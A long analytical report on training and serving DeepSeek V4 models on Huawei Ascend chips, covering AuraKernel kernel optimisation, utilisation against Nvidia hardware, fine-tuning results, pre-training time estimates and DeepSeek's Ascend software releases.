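To speed up the slowest kernels, the team built AuraKernel, an agent based on a language model. A mathematical solver first chooses how to cut the data into blocks that fit the chip's small internal memories. It estimates how long loading, calculating and storing will take, and looks for block sizes that make the slowest of the three as fast as possible. The agent then edits the code, tests whether the answers are still correct and times the kernel on a real chip. It keeps a new version only if that version is at least 2% faster. Otherwise, the agent can go back to an earlier version and try another approach.

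Neighbouring tokens select almost the same entries in attention, but the original code fetched those entries again for every token. AuraKernel's version handles several tokens together and reads the whole range of earlier entries in order, including some that no token selected. This made the slowest attention kernel 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. The gain may shrink on very long texts, where the range includes many more unneeded entries.

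A simple normalisation kernel improved much more, becoming 11.9 times as fast. AuraKernel tuned 14 such general-purpose kernels, making them 2.06 times as fast on average.

The team also merged chains of small operations into single kernels so intermediate results could stay on the chip. In V4's activation function, for example, the original software created separate arrays for limits, comparisons and format conversions. A single kernel now does this work 8.9 times as fast in the forward pass. Across the seven groups of operations the team reports, merging and rewriting cut the time from 10.2 to 3.5 seconds per step.

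That is a saving of less than 7 seconds, while the whole step became about 51 seconds shorter. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from less communication and waiting. The paper's text does not give the MFU after each change, so the improvement cannot be divided more exactly.

### Comparison with Nvidia chips

The closest published comparison is DeepSeek-V3, another large mixture-of-experts model. Zhao and colleagues reported an MFU of 38.9% or 43.7% for its training on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, depending on how they counted the computation in attention.

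| | V4-Pro on Ascend 910C | V3 on Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of training | Post-training | Pre-training |
| MFU | 34.2% | 38.9–43.7% |
| Assumed 16-bit peak per chip (TFLOPS) | 780 | 989 |
| Useful speed per chip (TFLOPS) | About 267 | About 385–432 |

By MFU, the Shenzhen team came fairly close to DeepSeek's efficiency. But MFU compares a chip with its own peak, and the 910C's peak is lower than the H800's. Each 910C did about 62% to 69% as much useful work as an H800. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly made a similar estimate of the 910C's overall performance, putting it at 60% of an H100's.

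The comparison is imprecise. V3 did most of its multiplications in FP8, which the H800 handles at twice its 16-bit speed, but DeepSeek measured MFU against the 16-bit peak, which inflates the Nvidia figure. V4's attention is also harder to run efficiently than V3's, so the same team might have achieved a higher MFU with V3. But DeepSeek measured V3 during pre-training on a cluster that was probably at least twice as large, and utilisation usually falls as clusters grow.

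### What the models learned

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as deliveries, staffing and production. The model has to turn a written problem into equations and a program that solves them. In one test question, the task is to find the lowest weekly wage bill for a shop that needs at least 50 workers. Before training, V4-Flash allowed fractions of a worker and answered $28,125. The correct answer, with whole workers, is $28,250.

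The team trained the models in two stages. In continued pre-training, the models learned to predict the next token in documents about operations research, mixed with mathematics, code and general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from worked problems and solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Test | V4-Pro before | V4-Pro after | V4-Flash before | V4-Flash after |
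|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 86.51 | 92.04 | 91.35 | 93.15 |
| OptiBench | 70.00 | 70.17 | 72.50 | 72.83 |
| B4O-Feasible | 80.23 | 85.17 | 66.86 | 82.41 |
| B4O-ORGEval | 43.91 | 61.93 | 49.49 | 67.28 |
| Average | 70.16 | 77.33 | 70.05 | 78.92 |

V4-Flash's score with one attempt per problem rose from 60.54% to 71.81%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 67.83%. The July version of the *SLAI T-Rex* abstract gives task scores only for V4-Flash, and a later version adds V4-Pro's.

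The larger model, V4-Pro, started level with V4-Flash and finished slightly behind it. Anyone who wanted a model for this task could have trained V4-Flash at far lower cost, although training V4-Pro was a more demanding test of the hardware.

Most of the gain came on B4O-ORGEval, which checks whether the model's equations have the same structure as a reference solution. Part of that gain came from the model learning what the test expects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original V4-Flash scored 71.57% in one attempt, higher than the trained model's 59.39% without examples.

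These results show that the rewritten kernels were accurate enough for the model to learn, since a serious error in calculating the adjustments would probably have damaged the model. Like V4's coding scores, the results do not measure the chip's speed. V4-Pro also kept its general abilities. Its score on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics contest, rose from 70% to 86.67%, which is only five more correct answers.

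### Can outsiders check the results?

The team reported all the speed and stability figures, and Huawei, which sells the chips, was a partner. No independent group is known to have repeated the V4-Pro run.

Outsiders can check some of the paper's claims. The team says it has released its prompts, training schedules and monitoring settings, and V4's original weights are public. But it had promised, and not yet released, the optimised kernels that an outsider would need to reproduce the full speed. The paper's detailed measurements are also harder to dismiss than the announcement because they include unflattering results, such as the starting MFU and a larger training set that made the model worse on some tests.

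A buyer might also doubt that ordinary customers could do the same. The project took a month even with Huawei's help, and many of the new kernels suit only V4 or models with similar parts. AuraKernel could shorten this work for the next model, but someone must first give it a correct kernel to improve.

### Why this was not pre-training

Each step of the Shenzhen run involved much the same calculations as a step of pre-training. The model predicted tokens, the system worked out how to change every parameter, and the chips exchanged the results. This similarity is why the run counts as evidence about training. The name "continued pre-training" adds to the confusion, because that stage also uses the pre-training objective.

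DeepSeek's V4 could already write, reason and program when the Shenzhen team received it. The team made small adjustments with a low learning rate, which limits how far the parameters move in each step. Pre-training starts from random parameter values and makes much larger changes, so it is more likely to become unstable. DeepSeek had to deal with sudden jumps in V4's error during pre-training.

The team also used a different method of updating the parameters than DeepSeek did. It used AdamW, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with Muon, according to vLLM. Repeating DeepSeek's recipe on Ascend would require running Muon efficiently there too.

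The Shenzhen run covered only part of post-training. DeepSeek's own post-training included reinforcement learning, according to Nvidia's documentation for V4-Pro, but the Shenzhen team left this for future work.

### How long pre-training would take

The earlier rule of thumb puts V4-Pro's pre-training at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If 1,000 chips each had a peak of 780 trillion operations a second and used 34% of it, the time would be

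(9.7 × 10²⁴) / (1,000 × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 420 days. More chips would shorten this, but only if utilisation held up.

| Number of 910Cs | MFU | Time to pre-train V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.67% (the original recipe) | About 1,230 days |
| 1,000 | 34% | About 420 days |
| 7,000 | 34% | About 60 days |
| 7,000 | 20% | About 100 days |

These estimates assume the chips never stop. They count only the successful run, not the smaller experiments and failed attempts before it, and they leave out most of the computation for attention. If the June cluster had 500 chips instead of 1,000, it would need about 850 days.

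Huawei has made enough chips for such a run. Seven thousand 910Cs would fill about 18 supernodes, and customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes by September. It is less certain that 18 of them could work in sync, because links between supernodes are slower than links inside one, and each additional chip makes a failure more likely.

### Stability over long runs

The paper's evidence on stability is an 800-step training run of V4-Flash on the team's 64 chips. The system skipped no steps and produced no invalid numbers, and the model's error fell smoothly. For V4-Pro, the June reports describe more than 1,500 steps with the same result. Kuai Keji calls this several days of continuous training, but 1,500 steps of 27 seconds take only about 11 hours. Many of the steps may have been run before the improvements, when each step took longer.

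Eleven hours on 1,000 chips is about 11,000 chip-hours, while pre-training V4-Pro would take about 10 million. With 95% confidence, a run of that length without a failure rules out only failure rates above roughly one per 3,700 chip-hours. At that rate, a 7,000-chip cluster would have a failure about every half hour. The true rate is probably much lower, and a well-designed system can restart from a saved copy of the model after a failure. But stability was reportedly one of the problems that stopped DeepSeek's training on Ascend in 2025, and the Shenzhen runs were too short to show whether Huawei had solved it.

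## DeepSeek's Ascend software and the plan to train V5, September to December 2026

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of software it uses to train and run its models. On 1 December it added the code that serves V4.1-Flash to its customers on Ascend chips. This code is the best evidence so far that Ascend can serve a large model to the public. Between the two releases, a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950, but this is still unconfirmed. Few other developers are known to use DeepSeek's Ascend software.

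### The September release

The release consists of a programming language and five libraries. According to DoNews, each corresponds to something DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips.

| Component | Purpose |
|---|---|
| TileLang | A language and compiler for writing kernels |
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication |
| DeepEP | Communication between chips, such as sending tokens to experts and back |
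| TileKernels | Routine vector calculations and memory operations |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention, for long contexts |
| DeepSelect | Fast selection of data, which sparse attention needs to pick cache entries |

DeepSeek reported that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an unsigned news item, puts sparse attention at 98.5% of the chip's peak and communication at 90 to 95% of link bandwidth. These figures, even if right, are for individual operations. A complete system is slower because chips also wait for data and for each other. For example, the Shenzhen team's V4-Pro training reached only 34% of peak on the older 910C.

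Huawei's engineers helped with the work, and the two companies are also developing a 128-chip supernode based on the Ascend 950. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people who said DeepSeek was helping shape the design of Huawei's future chips.

DeepSeek has reportedly advised Nvidia in a similar way. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek with technical questions, and that its engineers suggested design changes to ease a data-transfer bottleneck. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) places the visit around the release of V3.

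### How a shared kernel language saves work

龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* quotes DeepSeek as wanting a general language that is easy to program and still gets the most out of a chip. To write a fast kernel in CUDA, an engineer has to manage several levels of memory, divide the work among the cores and time each transfer. In TileLang, the engineer cuts the calculation into blocks, or tiles, and states where each tile is stored and how many stages of loading and calculating should overlap, and the compiler works out the rest. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* reports that a matrix multiplication kernel that usually takes more than 500 lines of CUDA takes just over 30 in TileLang.

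Researchers at Peking University first developed TileLang on top of an open-source compiler, Apache TVM. TileLang keeps its chip-specific parts in a separate back end. To multiply two tiles, the Nvidia back end produces instructions for Nvidia's matrix units, and the Ascend back end produces code in Ascend C, Huawei's low-level language. The parts that compile, load and launch the kernel stay the same.

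If a model needs 200 kernels and has to run on two types of chip, writing separate kernels for each type takes 400 kernels. A shared language ideally takes 200 kernels and one back end for each type of chip. The saving recurs whenever DeepSeek changes its model, because a new kind of attention needs one new kernel instead of one for each type of chip.

In practice the saving is smaller. A tile that fits in one chip's internal memory may be too large for another's, so engineers still have to tune many kernels for each chip. Shan and colleagues explain that Ascend also has separate cores for matrix and vector work, each of which can run its own code. A kernel that multiplies matrices and then applies an activation function has to coordinate both types of core.

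DeepSeek has separate Ascend repositories for DeepGEMM and DeepEP, and it promises only that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a fast Ascend counterpart. 雷峰网's subheading overstates this by saying that one set of code can run on every chip. Official Ascend support covers the 950, so owners of the older 910C may benefit less.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of a 950PR

Three weeks after the release, Shan and Patel published independent measurements of a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. They used a pointer chase, a test in which each piece of data contains the address of the next. The chip can't fetch ahead, so the test measures the delay of each read.

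With up to 18 blocks of work running at once, a read took about 134 nanoseconds. The delay rose to 182 nanoseconds at 56 blocks and jumped to 391 at 64. Shan and Patel conclude that the chip has 56 vector cores, two for each matrix core, so the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. They also compared delays across all the cores and found two groups of cores, which match the processor's two dies.

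Because of the jump at 64 blocks, engineers may need to divide a kernel's work differently for the 28-core and 32-core versions of the 950PR. If the 32-core version also has two vector cores per matrix core, it has 64 vector cores and can run 64 equal blocks in one round. The 28-core version needs two rounds for the same blocks, which could take almost twice as long.

Shan and Patel found many versions of the 950PR and 950DT, which differ in core count, cache size and memory stack height. They explain that only some of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, because others have defects, run too slowly or use too much power. Huawei grades both and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, so buyers get less uniform chips. Nvidia grades only the processors.

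The different versions have been observed, but the reason for them is partly inferred, and Shan and Patel think some may exist only for testing or in software. The chip they tested also doesn't fit the pairing neatly, because it has the lower core count but the full 128 gigabytes of memory. That memory could still be slower than the best grade.

Their forecast that DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's system by 2028, or even 2027, is a judgement based on the progress of the software and on pressure inside and outside DeepSeek to use Chinese technology. Shan and colleagues were more cautious in June, when they praised Huawei's launch-day support for V4 but left open whether the company could catch up with Nvidia, which releases a new chip design every year. DeepSeek's September release is a good reason for more confidence, at least about inference. The latency tests add little support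 for the forecast because they show how the chip is laid out, not how fast it runs a model.

### V4.1-Flash in production on Ascend

Besides fast kernels, a company serving a model needs a program that receives requests, groups them into batches, tracks each conversation's KV cache and assigns work to the chips. DeepSeek's program is DeepInfer, which it first published on 20 October with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

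The December release contains the production version for Ascend, with improvements to kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. DeepSeek says in its announcement that this version already handles large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the published figures cover two hours of operation. DeepSeek measured them on a machine with 128 Ascend 950DTs, as detailed in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026).

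| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median time to the first token of the answer | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed in each conversation | 137.9 tokens a second |
| Input handled per chip, including cached tokens | 929,600 tokens a second |
| Input handled per chip, excluding cached tokens | 26,030 tokens a second |
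| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan (about $17) an hour |

The cache accounts for much of the short wait. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step of a task, and the system can reuse stored results for the part that has not changed, which is most of it. With 97.2% of the input in the cache, the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request. At 26,030 tokens a second, that is about a tenth of a second of work for one chip. Without the cache, the same request would take one chip 3.8 seconds, although several chips could share the work. A customer who submits a long document for the first time should therefore expect to wait longer than 277 milliseconds.

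DeepSeek's figure of 138 tokens a second is for a single conversation, though 凤凰网科技's headline gives it as the output of a single card. A chip normally serves many conversations at once, so its total output should be much higher.

For comparison, Nvidia demonstrated V4-Pro on its Blackwell chips in April at more than 150 tokens a second per user. V4-Pro uses about three times as many parameters per token as V4.1-Flash, so Nvidia's system was doing more work at a slightly higher speed. But DeepSeek's figure came from a live service, which also has to keep its costs down.

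The revenue figure may matter more to potential buyers. 雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek ordered at least 160,000 950DTs for $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. At $17 an hour, a chip running around the clock at the same load would bring in revenue equal to its purchase price in about 40 days. This calculation leaves out the cost of electricity, staff and buildings, and perhaps the rest of the server. Few other companies have as much traffic as DeepSeek to keep their chips busy, or as many repeated requests.

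DeepSeek's production use is stronger evidence than Huawei's launch announcement in April. A company can prepare a launch demonstration with a few well-chosen requests, but a live service must handle prompts of every length, sudden peaks in demand and broken hardware. DeepSeek would risk losing customers if Ascend gave wrong or slow answers. The code is also available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone with enough 950DTs can try to reproduce the results.

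The evidence still comes from DeepSeek, which chose the two hours. The announcement doesn't give the share of traffic that Ascend handles, the number of machines in service or how often they fail. The chip is the 950DT, whereas the orders reported in April were for the 950PR, which has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. A similar number of 950PRs would probably generate text more slowly.

### Reports about V5

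TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a 3 November report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited "multiple industry sources". Li says the Ascend 950 would be V5's core training hardware. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei is known to have confirmed the plan. The sourcing is weaker than it was for the advance orders in April, when the information came from people with direct knowledge, because "industry sources" could also mean suppliers or investors who heard about the plan second-hand.

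In September, TechNode (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek would use them for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Two weeks later, however, The Information reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that training on Huawei's or other Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed.

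Both accounts could be true, since Bloomberg reported on one order and Liang was describing a longer-term aim. DeepSeek could also have changed its plans by November. At the end of September it still trained mainly on Nvidia chips, according to 雷峰网, and was training a model with 2 trillion parameters.

The plan is plausible because DeepSeek has few good alternatives. It can't legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China two weeks after the V5 report. However, DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Ascend reportedly failed in 2025.

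### What V5 would need from the Ascend 950

V5's size is not public, but V4-Pro can serve as a yardstick. Its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek used 30% of a 950DT's peak FP8 speed, finishing the same run in 60 days would take

(9.7 × 10²⁴) / (1.034 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 6,000 chips

Those 6,000 chips are less than 4% of the reported order. A model that needed ten times the computation would take 60,000 chips, still less than 40% of the order. Once Huawei has delivered the order, DeepSeek should have enough 950DTs for a large training run, although it can't use the same chips to serve customers during the run.

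The kernels seem to be the most advanced part of the preparation. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's training kernels in TileLang, and all the TileLang kernels it trains with now have Ascend versions. It has also ported the main libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication. This is probably the strongest public evidence that DeepSeek seriously intends to train on Ascend, since it wouldn't need training kernels just to serve finished models.

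Synchronising the chips is harder. In each training step, the system has to add up the changes that different groups of chips calculate. Nvidia's communication library for this is NCCL, and Huawei's is HCCL. 雷峰网 says that they differ in their interfaces, speed and handling of faults, and that a mistake in converting code from one to the other could ruin a training run without producing an error message. For example, if the sum left out one group's results, the model might still improve but more slowly, and engineers could take days to notice.

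The Ascend 950 has a separate communication engine that helps with this. Shan and colleagues say it can add numbers as it moves them, which leaves the main cores free to calculate. But 6,000 chips would fill about 47 of the 128-chip supernodes, and the links between supernodes would also have to be fast enough.

DeepSeek would also want training runs on Ascend to be exactly repeatable, as they were for V4. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek wrote V4's kernels to add numbers in a fixed order regardless of how many requests or texts the chip processes together. This rules out some of the fastest methods. Ascend's cores and memories are arranged differently, so engineers would have to find new ways to make fixed-order addition fast.

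Even if each chip failed only once in five years on average, a cluster of 6,000 would have a failure about every seven hours. DeepSeek gains experience with failures on the 950DT from running its live service, but failures do far less damage in inference than in training.

### Use by other developers

If only DeepSeek benefits from the new software, it will do little for wider demand. Most known examples of other companies using Ascend are small, began before the release, or don't involve DeepSeek's libraries.

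Some outsiders have run V4-Flash on older Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a guide from the cloud software company Alauda, describes a system of 16 Ascend 910B3 cards that the company tested with up to 32 requests at a time. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* covers a smaller version, with weights of about 151 gigabytes, on eight cards of 32 gigabytes each. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* explains how to run the model on a single server of either of the two older Ascend generations. These guides show that a company can serve V4-Flash on modest hardware it may already own. However, they use the open-source vLLM rather than DeepInfer, and the 32 simultaneous requests in Alauda's test are far below the scale of a public service.

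The most detailed account of another developer using Ascend is 南方都市报's *与华为共生的模型创业公司，不只有DeepSeek* (2026). It reports that 魔芯科技 (Moxin), a Hangzhou company that makes world models, which generate interactive video, uses Ascend for training as well as inference. Moxin says its model of about 14 billion parameters, released in July, costs 30 to 50% as much to run on Ascend as existing world models of the same size. Huawei's investment arm has invested in Moxin, and Huawei engineers work on site. Moxin's chief executive, Chen Tianrun, considers the company lucky to have this support, because comparable help from a foreign chip maker would be expensive or impossible to get.

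Huawei has also stationed engineers at DeepSeek for long periods. Such help makes Ascend usable for selected partners, but Huawei can't offer it to every customer. DeepSeek's published code could partly replace this help, especially for companies whose models resemble V4.

There are a few examples of training too. In May the Chinese AI company ModelBest and Tsinghua University released BitCPM-CANN, a model for phones and other small devices that was trained on Ascend, according to 每经网. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined whether this was technically plausible. If this is true, Chinese hardware has already supported training on a far larger scale than the Shenzhen project. But the claim is Meituan's own, and it refers to Chinese accelerators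 in general, not Ascend specifically.

Two days after the December release, analysts cited by 中财网 predicted that it would speed up the adaptation of other Chinese models, including GLM and Alibaba's Qwen, to Chinese chips. They also expected companies to run their models on Ascend and keep Nvidia's GPUs for training, roughly as DeepSeek was doing in September.

Demand was rising before this software came out. On 11 September, nearly three weeks before the first release, the Chinese press reported that Huawei, Cambricon and others had raised the prices of some AI chips by 20 to 50% within two months. In the short run, the software could leave other buyers waiting longer. The investment bank Jefferies expects DeepSeek to get priority access to new Ascend chips because its models are compatible with them, and DeepSeek's reported order equals more than a fifth of the 950PRs Huawei planned to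 ship in 2026.
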